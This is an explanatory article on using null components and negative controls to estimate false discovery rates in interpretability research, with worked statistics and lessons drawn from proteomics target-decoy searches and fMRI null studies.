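# Using deliberately chosen null components to estimate false discovery rates in interpretability

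## What is a null component, and what question does it answer?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the internal parts of a neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. Engineers design the training process, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour, so nobody knows in advance what a given part does. Researchers therefore search through thousands of parts and report the few that seem to carry a mechanism, such as a part that tracks whether a film review is favourable. Some of these reports are wrong, and it is hard to tell how many.

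A null component is a part of a model, or an artificial stand-in for one, that researchers choose before the analysis because it should lack the effect they are looking for. They then analyze it exactly like the other components. If many null components show up as findings, the remaining findings are suspect. Other sciences call this a negative control, and Coston (2026) explains in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that a real effect should not appear where it logically cannot exist. Whether interpretability researchers can estimate an error rate from such controls depends on some statistics and on exactly what it means for an effect to be absent.

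### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which it updates layer by layer. A *neuron* computes one of these numbers, and an *attention head* moves information from one token to another.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that single neurons usually respond to several kinds of feature, and so do attention heads. Many researchers therefore study *directions* instead. The activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space that doesn't line up with any single axis.

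A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second model that finds such directions by learning to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Its training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many directions at once. A *latent* is one learned direction together with the number that measures how strongly it is present on a given token. The set is large even for small networks. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, worked with 32,768 latents from a single layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters.

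A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as sentiment, from the activations. Probing only observes the network, while *steering* and *ablation* intervene on it. Steering adds a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Ablation sets a component's activity to zero or to an average value to see what changes in the output. A *circuit* is a group of connected components that carry out a task together. "Component" or "unit" refers here to any of these, from a neuron to a circuit.

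### From thousands of candidates to a named mechanism

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it, describing what the pieces do, and validating the descriptions. The second step is often a pipeline with a score and a threshold. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) contains a typical one. For each latent, the pipeline finds the next token that is most over-represented when the latent is active, and divides its frequency there by its overall frequency. This ratio is the latent's enrichment. If "Paris" makes up 0.1% of next tokens overall but 0.5% of those where a latent is active, the enrichment is five. That is above the pipeline's threshold of four, so the latent gets the label "Paris".

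A search this large can produce many false positives. Take the 32,768 latents again and suppose that a researcher tests each one for correlation with a sentiment label, accepting those with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the latent had no relation to sentiment, so an unrelated latent has a 5% chance of passing. Even if none of the latents were related to sentiment, the researcher would still get about 1,638 hits on average (0.05 × 32,768). Heavy overlap between latents doesn't change this average, but it makes the count vary more from one dataset to the next. The smallest p-value would be around 0.00003, which looks like strong evidence if the number of latents tested is ignored.

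This is the multiple-testing problem. Geneticists met it when they began to test thousands of genes at a time, and Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, proposed measuring significance by the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. The Bonferroni method, a standard correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0000015. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, considers this too harsh because it misses real effects, and generally prefers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the false discovery rate instead.

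Both corrections need valid p-values, which many interpretability pipelines don't produce. The enrichment score above is the best result over every token in the vocabulary, so the search for latents contains a second search over tokens. Other pipelines accept a latent because a language model found a common theme in the texts that activate it most. No textbook formula gives the probability that an empty unit passes a step like that, but researchers can estimate it with null components, which are units that should be empty. They put these units through the whole procedure, including its filters and judgement calls, and count how many are accepted.

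### Choosing the nulls beforehand and hiding them

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* applies the enrichment test to four kinds of null: a random direction, a latent with its coordinates scrambled, a noisy copy of a learned latent, and a latent that almost never fires. The test rejected all sixteen nulls, one of each kind in each of four combinations of model and layer. This is some evidence that the test rarely accepts nulls, but a test that wrongly accepted one in ten would still reject all sixteen about 19% of the time.

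The nulls need to be chosen before the results are known. A researcher who picks them afterwards, or who may drop some of them, can always decide that the ones that passed were meaningful after all, and the estimated error rate then falls to zero regardless of how well the pipeline works. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, advise epidemiologists to specify beforehand what they will count as a null result. They also describe a widely used definition under which a control must have no causal link to the outcome (or exposure) under study and must be open to the same biases as the variable it stands in for. A random direction can fail the second condition if it fires in a pattern unlike any learned latent, because the pipeline may then reject it for reasons unrelated to meaning.

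Still, a null component may not be empty. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) defines an experimental control as a deliberate set of conditions that encodes an assumption drawn from prior knowledge. In one of its examples, a brain-stimulation study, some people who received no intervention still showed a significant change in response accuracy. That result cast doubt on the changes in the treated groups, but it could also have cast doubt on the assumption that accuracy wouldn't change without an intervention. Researchers who write down such an assumption beforehand can at least debate it honestly.

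Whoever does the scoring should not know which units are null. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, compared 83 matched pairs of evolutionary biology experiments, in which one of each pair recorded data blind and the other did not. Effects were about 27% larger in the non-blind experiments, though the pairs may have differed in other ways too, so blinding may not explain the whole gap. Naming what a set of text snippets has in common is at least as subjective as watching animals, and interpretability studies can use blinding too. In *SharedSAE* (2026), a jury of language models rated shuffled texts for the presence of a concept and for coherence, with the experimental conditions hidden, and every latent had a random latent of matched size as its control. Blinding also matters when scoring uses a numerical threshold, because the person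 who sets it has expectations. If that person can see which units are null and moves the threshold until they all fail, the null units' failure is no longer independent evidence that the pipeline works.

### Null with respect to which claim?

A unit is null only with respect to a chosen notion of relevance. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines null features this way and shows that the common notions can disagree about whether a feature is null. Two notions matter most here. A unit is a *statistical null* if its activity carries no information about the label or outcome, and a *causal null* if changing its activity does not change the outcome.

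In one of their examples, two units are each set to 0 or 1 by a separate coin flip, and the outcome is 1 exactly when they differ. Each unit alone is uncorrelated with the outcome, so a search by correlation discards both, yet flipping either one always changes the outcome. The opposite could happen in a network if a latent tracks sentiment perfectly but no later layer reads it. The latent would correlate with the label, but ablating it would have no effect on the output.

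In a subtler case, one unit acts on the output only through a second unit further along. Once the second unit's value is known, the first adds no information. A test that takes all the other units into account will therefore count the first unit as null, even though changing it still changes the output.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found the same split in working language models. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", to which the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had picked out 39 latents for this kind of task. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the fact, so it is only an illustration. They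 found stronger evidence across four pairs of models and autoencoders, where predictions from a linear probe got the direction of an ablation's effect right in only 17–35% of cases, while predictions from the model's own gradients (its local sensitivity to small changes) were right in 91–97%. They also prove that ordinary prompts reveal how the output responds only along the directions in which those prompts vary. An intervention can push the activations in other directions, so observation alone can't generally predict its effect.

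Even "causal" can refer to more than one claim. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies latents in GPT-2 that respond to particular names, on a task where the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence received something. Ablating one such latent lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.67 logits (units of the raw score behind the probabilities) on prompts where the latent's name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Ablating fifteen together left the model correct on 98% of prompts, because other pathways performed the same function. These latents are therefore not null for the claim "contributes to the answer", but they are effectively null for the claim "is necessary to the answer".

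The choice of null depends on the claim being tested, so the claim has to be stated first. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses a different label for each level of claim. A latent that correlates with a concept is a "candidate", one that survives matched controls is "validated", and only one that also passes intervention tests is "causal". A null suitable for judging whether a latent is a candidate may be useless for judging whether it is causal.

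### Null components and null systems

All the nulls so far sit inside a trained network, or at least act on its activations. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives a good example. When steering pushes Llama-3.3-70B off topic, the model occasionally corrects itself mid-answer. Setting 26 latents to zero reduced the rate of self-correction by 30–45% on fresh prompts. To test whether zeroing any similarly active latents would do the same, the study also zeroed random latents that fired about as often and as strongly. The rate went from 3.8% to 4.2%, a change within the margin of error.

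The other option is to make the whole network null. Researchers run the full pipeline on a system that contains no relevant mechanism, such as a network with random weights, and see whether the pipeline still returns an explanation, which it often does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term *dead salmon* for this, after a brain-imaging demonstration on a dead fish.

Null components share a network, a dataset and a pipeline run with the real candidates, so they can help estimate how many of that run's findings are false. A null system, such as a network with random weights, tests whether the method needs a trained network at all. Its activations may look quite unlike those of the trained network, so the share of its units that pass may not match the share of empty units that pass in the trained one. A random network also carries information, because different words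 still get different activations and a probe can use that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists milder versions of this test, such as re-randomising a single block of layers while leaving the rest of the network intact, which tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned.

The same work distinguishes two errors that a null system can expose. The first is failing to correct for many tests, which a standard correction fixes. The second, which that correction does not fix, is a mismatch between what the researchers measured and what they claim. For example, they may find that they can read a concept off the activations and report that the network computes it.

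### How a 5% error rate makes half the findings false

Suppose a pipeline examines 1,000 components, of which 50 have the claimed effect. It accepts 40 of these 50. It also accepts 5% of the 950 that lack the effect, which is 47.5 on average.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the effect | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Lacks the effect | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 87.5 | 912.5 | 1,000 |

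The pipeline's *power*, the share of real effects that it detects, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The *null acceptance rate* is the number of accepted null components divided by the number the researchers added. If they add 200 good nulls to this study, about ten will pass, a rate of 5%. But 47.5 of the 87.5 findings, or 54%, are false.

The share of false findings in one list is the *false discovery proportion*, which varies by chance. If 44 empty components end up on the list, the proportion is 44 out of 84, or 52%; if 52 do, it is 52 out of 92, or 57%. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the average of this proportion over many repetitions of the study. Formally, it is the expected value of V/R, where V is the number of false findings and R is the total number of findings, and V/R is set to zero when there are no findings.

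The 5% and the 54% are so far apart because they have different denominators. The null acceptance rate is a share of empty components, and the FDR is a share of findings. How the two relate depends on how common real effects are. Colquhoun works through a similar case with 1,000 tests, 100 real effects, 80% power and a 5% threshold: 80 true findings, 45 false ones, and so 36% false. If half of all tests concern real effects, the figure drops to 6%. If none do, every finding is false, and the null acceptance rate is 5% throughout. (Colquhoun was writing about how to read a single test and not about searches. In Colquhoun (2015), *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, he allowed that "false discovery rate" might have been a mistaken choice of words, since the literature on multiple comparisons uses the same term in a different context.)

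The false share of a pipeline's findings also depends on its power, the fraction of real components it finds. If the pipeline in the table found only 10 of the 50 real components, its null acceptance rate would still be 5%, but the false share of its findings would rise to 83%. A pipeline that accepts nothing has a null acceptance rate of zero but finds no real components. So a study also needs positive controls, units known to have the effect, to check that the test can detect it.

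In a real study, researchers would not know the 950 in the table. They would see their 87 or 88 findings and the ten nulls that passed, and to estimate the false discovery rate they would have to assume something about the components they tested.

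## How do results on null components become a false discovery rate?

The simplest assumption is that a candidate without the effect passes as often as a null does, which in that example is 5% of the time. If none of the 1,000 candidates had the effect, about 50 would pass, and 50 is 57% of the findings. This estimate is slightly higher than the true figure of 54% because 50 of the candidates did have the effect and couldn't become false findings.

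The general formula is:

estimated FDR = null acceptance rate × number of candidates ÷ number of findings

### From 2% of the nulls to half of the findings

Suppose a larger pipeline accepts 400 of the 10,000 latents it examines, and 10 of 500 nulls. The null acceptance rate is only 2%, but at that rate the pipeline would accept about 200 of the 10,000 latents if they were all null. So up to about half of the 400 findings may be false.

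This is an upper estimate, because multiplying by 10,000 treats every candidate as empty. The excess is usually small. If about 200 of the findings are real and the pipeline detects half of all real components, the model contains about 400 real components. That leaves 9,600 empty candidates and 192 false findings, so the false discovery rate is 48% instead of 50%. The excess becomes large only when real effects are common. If half of the 10,000 latents had the effect, the same null acceptance rate would produce 100 false findings, for a false discovery rate of 25%.

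Ten acceptances are also too few to estimate the null acceptance rate precisely. The exact 95% interval for 10 out of 500 is about 1.0% to 3.7%. Each percentage point of null acceptance adds 25 points to the estimated false discovery rate, so the interval for that rate is roughly 24% to 91%. Chance variation in how many empty candidates pass matters much less. At a true rate of exactly 2%, the number of false findings would usually be between 170 and 230, provided the latents behave independently.

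The interval also assumes that the nulls pass or fail independently. If the 500 nulls are ten noisy copies each of fifty latents, copies of the same latent will tend to pass or fail together, and the real uncertainty is larger. With very few nulls, the estimate is close to useless. Even rejecting all sixteen nulls, as in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, is compatible with a null acceptance rate of up to 21%. In the example above, a rate of 4% would be enough to account for every finding.

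The formula can give an estimate above 100%. If 30 of the 500 nulls had passed, the estimate would be 150%. The true rate can't exceed 100%, so such an estimate means the nulls passed at a higher rate than the candidates, either by chance or because the nulls were poor stand-ins.

### The equal-chance assumption

The calculation assumes that the pipeline is as likely to accept a null component as it is to accept a candidate that lacks the effect. This *equal-chance assumption* has to hold for the whole procedure, from the first activity filter to the final label.

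Adding more nulls reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the estimate if nulls and empty latents pass the pipeline at different rates. Suppose the pipeline accepts 4% of empty latents but only 2% of random directions, because random directions fire in patterns that an early filter rejects. All 400 findings could then be false while the estimate stayed at 50%, and testing 50,000 random directions would just narrow the interval around the wrong number. It is less harmful if nulls pass more easily than empty latents, since the estimate is then too high and researchers will distrust some real findings.

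If the threshold is fixed in advance, nulls and empty candidates need only be equally likely to be accepted. Using the nulls to choose the threshold requires a stronger condition. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, state it as *exchangeability*, meaning that swapping scores between nulls and empty candidates would leave the joint probability of the data unchanged. The paper also requires these scores to be independent of the scores of the real effects. Its main application is the search for faint galaxies, where each local maximum in a processed image is a candidate and the local minima, with their signs flipped, serve as nulls. This assumes that noise produces peaks and troughs alike, while a galaxy produces peaks. Neural networks have no such obvious symmetry. Independence is also doubtful, because an empty latent may overlap with a real one and inherit part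 of its score.

### A p-value for each component

The simple estimate applies to a whole list of components. To measure the evidence for a single component, researchers can compare its score with the nulls' scores. If b of the B nulls score at least as high as the component, its *Monte Carlo p-value* is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

This works even for the enrichment score, because the search over tokens inflates the nulls' scores as well.

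The extra 1 counts the component itself. If the component is empty and exchangeable with the nulls, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it beats all the nulls with probability 1/(B + 1). In that case b/B would be zero, which wrongly implies that an empty component could never beat all the nulls by chance. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows how using b/B increases false positives. With 20 nulls and a 5% threshold, researchers who use b/B accept a component when at most one null scores at least as high, which happens to an empty component 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. The problem is worse in large searches. In the paper's example, geneticists test 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing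 can remove them.

With the correction, a p-value computed from 500 nulls can't be lower than 1/501, or about 0.002. The Bonferroni threshold for 10,000 tests is 0.000005, which a component could reach only with about 200,000 nulls.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding because it accounts for the number of findings. Researchers choose the false discovery rate they will tolerate, α, and sort the m p-values from smallest to largest. They find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and accept the first k components.

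With ten components and an α of 5%, the limits rise from 0.005 to 0.050 in steps of 0.005. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.006, 0.017, 0.019 and 0.030, and the other five are above 0.2. The fourth p-value is the last one below its limit, which is 0.020, so the procedure accepts the first four components, even though the third p-value is above its limit of 0.015. Bonferroni would accept only the first. As in the simple estimate, ten empty components would produce an average of 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 p-values of 0.019 or less, which is just under 5% of the four findings.

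The resemblance is exact when the p-values come from nulls. Substituting (b + 1)/(B + 1) for the k-th p-value turns the Benjamini–Hochberg condition into

(b + 1)/(B + 1) × m/k ≤ α

which is the simple estimate with a 1 added to each of the two null counts. Mary and Roquain prove that the resulting list has a false discovery rate of at most α times the share of candidates that are empty, given exchangeability. For the 400 latents above, the corrected estimate is 11/501 × 25, or 55%. If the researchers wanted a list with an FDR of 10%, they would need at least 200 latents that outscored every one of the 500 nulls.

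All the p-values share one set of nulls, so if the nulls happen to score low, every candidate looks better at once. The original guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg required independent p-values, but *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that the guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the same result. Other procedures can fail under this dependence. For example, Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether there is any real effect at all, has a false alarm rate of about 20% instead of 5% when there are three times as many candidates as nulls.

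The guarantee also holds only on average over possible null sets. Bates and colleagues found in simulations that it can fail systematically for researchers who work with an unlucky set. They construct stricter p-values that hold for, say, 90% of null sets but have somewhat less power. If a laboratory builds one bank of null latents and reuses it for every study, an unlucky draw would affect all of its results in the same direction.

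### Target-decoy competition in proteomics

Proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, has relied on nulls for years. Researchers cut the proteins in a sample into short chains called peptides, break these up in a mass spectrometer, and record the masses of the fragments as a spectrum. Software compares each spectrum with the predicted spectra of all the peptides in a database and returns the best match. It returns one even if the right peptide isn't in the database, much as every latent has some token it favours most. *False discovery rates in spectral identification* (Jeong, Kim and Bandeira, 2012) reports that only 20–40% of matches are plausible in most experiments.

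The standard way to find the good ones is *target-decoy competition*:

1. For every real protein (a target), create a decoy by reversing or shuffling its sequence. Reversing GCNKYQWR, for example, gives RWQYKNCG.
2. Search each spectrum against targets and decoys together and keep only the best match.
3. Sort the matches by score and pick a threshold.
4. Divide the number of decoys above the threshold by the number of targets above it. This is the estimated FDR.
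5. Discard the decoys and report the targets.

Here the equal-chance assumption is that a wrong match is equally likely to be a target or a decoy. The number of decoys above the threshold then estimates the number of wrong targets above it, without multiplication. He, Fu and colleagues (2015) prove in *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy* that, for a fixed threshold, the resulting FDR estimate is on average no smaller than the true FDR.

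The ratio of decoys to targets stops being a safe estimate of the FDR when researchers lower the threshold as far as the ratio allows. He and colleagues give a simple counterexample. Suppose that every match is wrong, perhaps because someone loaded the wrong database. Half the time the highest-scoring match is a target, so the ratio is 0/1 and the procedure accepts at least one false peptide with an estimated FDR of zero. The true FDR is therefore at least 50%. Adding 1 to the number of decoys fixes this. Each wrong match is equally likely to be a target or a decoy, so on average slightly fewer than one wrong target appears before the first decoy in the ranking, and the same holds between each decoy and the next. The expected number of wrong targets after D decoys is therefore no more than D + 1.

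An incorrect match is rarely exactly as likely to be a target as a decoy. Lee, Park and Kim (2022), in *False discovery rate estimation using candidate peptides for each spectrum*, counted the targets and decoys eligible for each spectrum and found exactly equal chances in only about 1–5% of cases. Most of the others were close to equal, and correcting for the imbalance changed the number of accepted matches in a human cell dataset by less than 0.3%. Small imbalances seem to do little harm if they don't favour targets or decoys overall.

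#### Searching targets and decoys separately

Some laboratories search the two databases separately, which gives every spectrum a best target and a best decoy. This is closer to scoring components and nulls one by one, and the simple estimate is again too high, because a spectrum with a correct target still has a best decoy that counts as evidence of error. Jeong and colleagues checked this with spectra from known proteins, to which they added matches that had to be wrong. In a small database, where many matches were correct, separate searches with an estimated FDR of 5% had an actual rate of 2.1% or 2.4%, depending on the search program.

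The remedy is to multiply the estimated false discovery rate by the share of candidates that are empty. Granholm, Noble and Käll (2012), in *A cross-validation scheme for machine learning algorithms in shotgun proteomics*, note that researchers can estimate this share from low scores, where real effects are scarce. The same method would work for latents. If 60% of nulls but only 54% of candidates score below some low cutoff, then at most about 90% of the candidates are empty (54 ÷ 60), and an estimated false discovery rate of 50% falls to 45%.

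#### How pipelines break the assumption

Larger errors appear when a pipeline treats nulls and candidates differently. In a two-pass search, the software first picks out proteins that seem to be present, then searches the spectra again using only those. Jeong and colleagues found actual false discovery rates between 7% and 20% with this method when the estimate was 1%. When a protein in the sample passes the first search, all its peptides are included in the second, even ones that will attract false matches. Decoy proteins have no genuine peptides to help them pass the first search, so too few remain to represent those false matches.

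An interpretability pipeline could have the same problem if it filtered latents by group, for example by keeping only clusters or layers that show a strong effect. The filter would keep an empty latent in a cluster with a strong effect but remove a null whose cluster contains only nulls.

A false discovery estimate can also be wrong if the nulls behind it were used for training. Proteomics software often learns a scoring function from targets and decoys, and may learn accidental features of those particular decoys. Granholm and colleagues simulated 2,500 targets, of which 1,000 were correct, and 2,500 decoys. When the software trained and tested on the same matches, it reported too many discoveries and its error rates were wrong. Scoring each match with a model trained on other matches solved the problem. Researchers who adjust a labelling prompt until it rejects their null latents should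 likewise use only fresh nulls to estimate the false discovery rate.

The false discovery rate (FDR) also depends on what one counts. Jeong and colleagues took spectra from ten runs of the same sample and accepted matches at an estimated FDR of 5%. About 40% of the distinct peptides on the list were false, because correct matches were concentrated on the same few peptides while wrong ones were spread across many. Latents may behave similarly. If 380 real latents represent 60 concepts, and 20 false ones each have a different label, then 5% of the latents are false but 25% of the reported concepts are false.

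### Entrapment as a check on the stated rate

Since so much can go wrong, proteomics researchers also test the software by adding *entrapment* peptides, which cannot be in the sample, to the list of targets. These may come from another species or be shuffled versions of real peptides. The software doesn't receive the labels that mark them, so it treats them as ordinary targets and applies its decoys as usual. Afterwards the researchers use the labels to count how many entrapment peptides are among the discoveries.

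Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, examine how to turn that count into an error rate. Let N_T be the number of original targets discovered, N_E the number of entrapment peptides discovered, and r the number of entrapment peptides added per original target. The obvious fraction, N_E/(N_T + N_E), is only a lower bound, because it leaves out false discoveries among the original targets. The *combined* estimator adds these by assuming that each entrapment discovery stands for 1/r false targets:

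N_E(1 + 1/r)/(N_T + N_E)

This is an upper estimate on average, as it again treats every target as potentially false.

The *paired* method is more precise but needs a shuffled entrapment partner for each target. If a target is absent from the sample, it and its partner should be equally likely to get the higher score. So for every partner that passes while its target fails, there should be about one false target that passes while its partner fails. The method therefore adds one to the count of errors. If both pass and the partner scores higher, the target is false too, and there should be another such pair in which the false target scored higher. The method then adds two. If both pass and the target scores higher, the method adds nothing, since the target may well be real. *Accurate de novo sequencing of the modified proteome with OmniNovo* (2025) applies this method to software that identifies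 chemically modified peptides.

The table compares the estimators for a search with r = 1 that discovers 980 targets and 20 entrapment peptides. Of those 20, 12 are paired with a target that failed, one outscored a paired target that also passed, and seven scored below a paired target that passed.

| Estimator | Calculation | Result | Can provide evidence that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 20/1,000 | 2.0% | the stated FDR is too low |
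| Paired | (20 + 12 + 2)/1,000 | 3.4% | the stated FDR holds |
| Combined | 20 × 2/1,000 | 4.0% | the stated FDR holds |
| Sample | 20/980 | 2.04% | neither, according to Wen and colleagues |

If the software's stated FDR was 1%, the lower bound is evidence that the software failed to control the FDR at that level. If the stated FDR was 3.5%, the paired method supports it and the combined method is inconclusive.

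Wen and colleagues surveyed 17 published entrapment analyses and judged that only three had used a method that could show the FDR was under control. Eight had used the "sample" estimator in the last row, and four had wrongly taken the lower bound as proof of control. Two others also used the lower bound, but with at least five entrapment peptides per target, where it nearly equals the combined estimate. The rejected analyses include the test that Lee and colleagues ran on their own correction, but their count of eligible peptides doesn't depend on that test.

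They then tested three widely used programs for data-independent acquisition (DIA), which fragments many peptides at once and so records mixed spectra. None controlled its FDR consistently across the datasets. At a stated 1%, the FDR for whole proteins was clearly too high in 21 of 24 tests. For one program, the lower bounds ranged from 3.2% to 6.7%. Results for peptides were mostly inconclusive, with the stated 1% falling between the lower and upper estimates in 20 of 24 tests, but both programs tested on single-cell data failed for peptides too. On those data, one program reported up to 48% more discoveries than it would have at a true 1%. Understating errors therefore makes software look more productive in comparisons, and would do the same for interpretability methods ranked by how many features they find. ProteoBench's *DIA Ion Entrapment* benchmark, still in alpha, now lets developers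 run this kind of test on their own software.

Critics have called entrapment circular when it uses shuffled sequences to check software that already uses shuffled decoys. Wen and colleagues partly agree, but point out that the lower bound only requires the entrapment peptides to be absent from the sample, so their evidence that a tool fails to control the false discovery rate is still valid. The objection is stronger against evidence that a tool succeeds. If a pipeline sets its threshold with random directions and is then checked with more random directions, the two will agree even if both are far easier to reject than an empty latent. Early filters can also bias the estimate by discarding entrapment peptides for the same reason that they discard decoys. Yi and Fu (2026), in *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, show that the resulting estimate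 is too low, and correct it by tying each entrapment sequence to a target so that the filter keeps or drops both together.

### Is the simple estimate the flawed "sample" estimator?

The sample estimator is (N_E/r)/N_T. For a study with n nulls and m candidates, r is n/m, so the estimator equals (N_E/n) × m/N_T. This is the same as the simple estimate, which multiplies the null acceptance rate by the number of candidates and divides by the number of findings.

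Wen and colleagues object to the sample estimator mainly because it covers the wrong list of discoveries. The software treats entrapment peptides as ordinary targets and sets its threshold so that the FDR is, say, 1% among all the discoveries it makes. The sample estimator drops the entrapment peptides before calculating the false share. With r = 1, this removes about half of the false discoveries, so the result is about half the rate the software was supposed to control. Wen and colleagues demonstrated the gap by searching a mixture of 18 known proteins together with 636 times as many castor bean peptides. Any match to a castor bean peptide had to be false. The combined and paired estimates agreed closely with a direct count of the errors, and the sample estimate was well below it. But the direct count included entrapment peptides, so the experiment doesn't show that the sample estimate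 is wrong about the list without them.

Earlier results favour using decoys ÷ targets for the shorter list, which excludes the decoys. When Jeong and colleagues removed the decoys and set this ratio to 5%, the actual false share was 4.7% with one program and 5.1% with the other. When the combined formula for r = 1 was set to 5%, the false shares were only 2.3% and 2.5%, because that formula counts decoys that would not be reported.

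Interpretability researchers normally want the false discovery rate of the shorter list, which excludes the nulls, since nobody publishes null latents as discoveries. If the pipeline scores each unit separately against a fixed threshold, adding nulls changes neither the candidates' scores nor the list of findings. The main objection then doesn't apply, and Mary and Roquain's theorem covers this case, provided the estimate includes the two plus-ones and exchangeability holds. Wen and colleagues also tried a version of this approach, in which they scored targets and decoys without competition, computed p-values from the decoys and applied Benjamini–Hochberg. Their entrapment tests suggested that it was conservative, and it yielded substantially fewer discoveries than target-decoy competition.

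The choice of list matters little when nulls are scarce relative to latents. If a study accepts 10 of 500 nulls and 400 of 10,000 latents, r is 0.05, and the combined estimate is 10 × 21/410, or 51%, against 50% for the simple one. The mistake to avoid in such a study is reporting the lower bound as the error rate. Only 10 of the 410 accepted units are null, so the lower bound is 2.4%, which is too low by a factor of about 20.

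The objection does apply when units compete. Some pipelines report a fixed number of top-ranked components, and some sparse autoencoders let only the most active few latents fire on each token. Adding nulls to either will displace real candidates. If ten nulls reach a top 400, the estimate applies to the 390 latents that remain, while a run without nulls would report ten more from further down the ranking, where false findings are likely to be more common. Pipelines can avoid this by fixing the score needed for acceptance instead of the length of the list. For the autoencoders, researchers can compute each null's activity without adding it to the autoencoder, but the nulls then don't face the competition that real latents face, and may pass more or less often than an empty latent would.

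## What have null controls shown in neuroscience, genomics and drug safety?

Proteomics researchers can check their nulls by adding peptides they know are absent from the sample. Few other fields have such a direct check on the equal-chance assumption. In brain imaging, gene-editing screens and drug-safety studies, researchers have learned which nulls to trust by running many of them through standard procedures and comparing different kinds.

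### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. A typical image contains about 130,000 small blocks called voxels, and the analysis software tests each one for a change in signal during a task.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon with fMRI while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge what each person was feeling. The photographs appeared in ten-second blocks separated by 12 seconds of rest, and the researchers tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between photographs and rest. With a threshold of p < 0.001, a minimum cluster of three voxels and no correction for the number of tests, 16 voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.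 No voxels passed under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, even with the false discovery rate limit set at 25%, or under a correction for the *familywise error rate*, which is the probability of at least one false positive.

At p < 0.001, 8,064 tests of pure noise produce about eight false positives on average, so 16 isn't very surprising. The researchers had also smoothed the images, as is usual, which makes neighbouring voxels rise and fall together. False positives therefore tend to cluster, and requiring a minimum cluster size protects against them less than it seems to. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues cite a simulation in which a threshold of p < 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels produced "active" clusters from random noise almost every time. Many real studies didn't correct for multiple comparisons either, including 67 of 260 fMRI studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in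 2008 and 33 of 42 at one conference poster session.

One scan of one fish can show that a procedure produces false positives, but not how often. A scan of a dead fish also lacks the noise that heartbeat, breathing and head movement add to scans of a living brain, so it can't show whether the standard corrections work when that noise is present.

### Three million analyses of people at rest

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, used scans of 499 healthy people at rest as a noisier null. They made up task timings and ran 3 million random group analyses as if the people had been performing those tasks. Nobody had performed any task, so every "activation" was false. Any difference between two groups was also false, because both groups were healthy people. The researchers set three popular software packages to a familywise error rate of 5%, so at most 5% of the analyses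 should have contained a false positive.

The packages stayed within that limit when they tested voxels one at a time, but their error rate was far too high when they tested clusters, reaching 70% in the worst cases.

A cluster test marks every voxel above a *cluster-forming threshold*, then tests whether each group of adjacent marked voxels is larger than noise would produce. The size expected from noise comes from a formula that assumes a particular shape for spatial autocorrelation, the similarity between signals at nearby voxels. Eklund and colleagues traced most of the excess errors to real scans whose autocorrelation didn't have this shape. A permutation test doesn't need the formula. To compare two groups, it swaps people between them many times and records the largest cluster each time. Its error rate was close to 5%.

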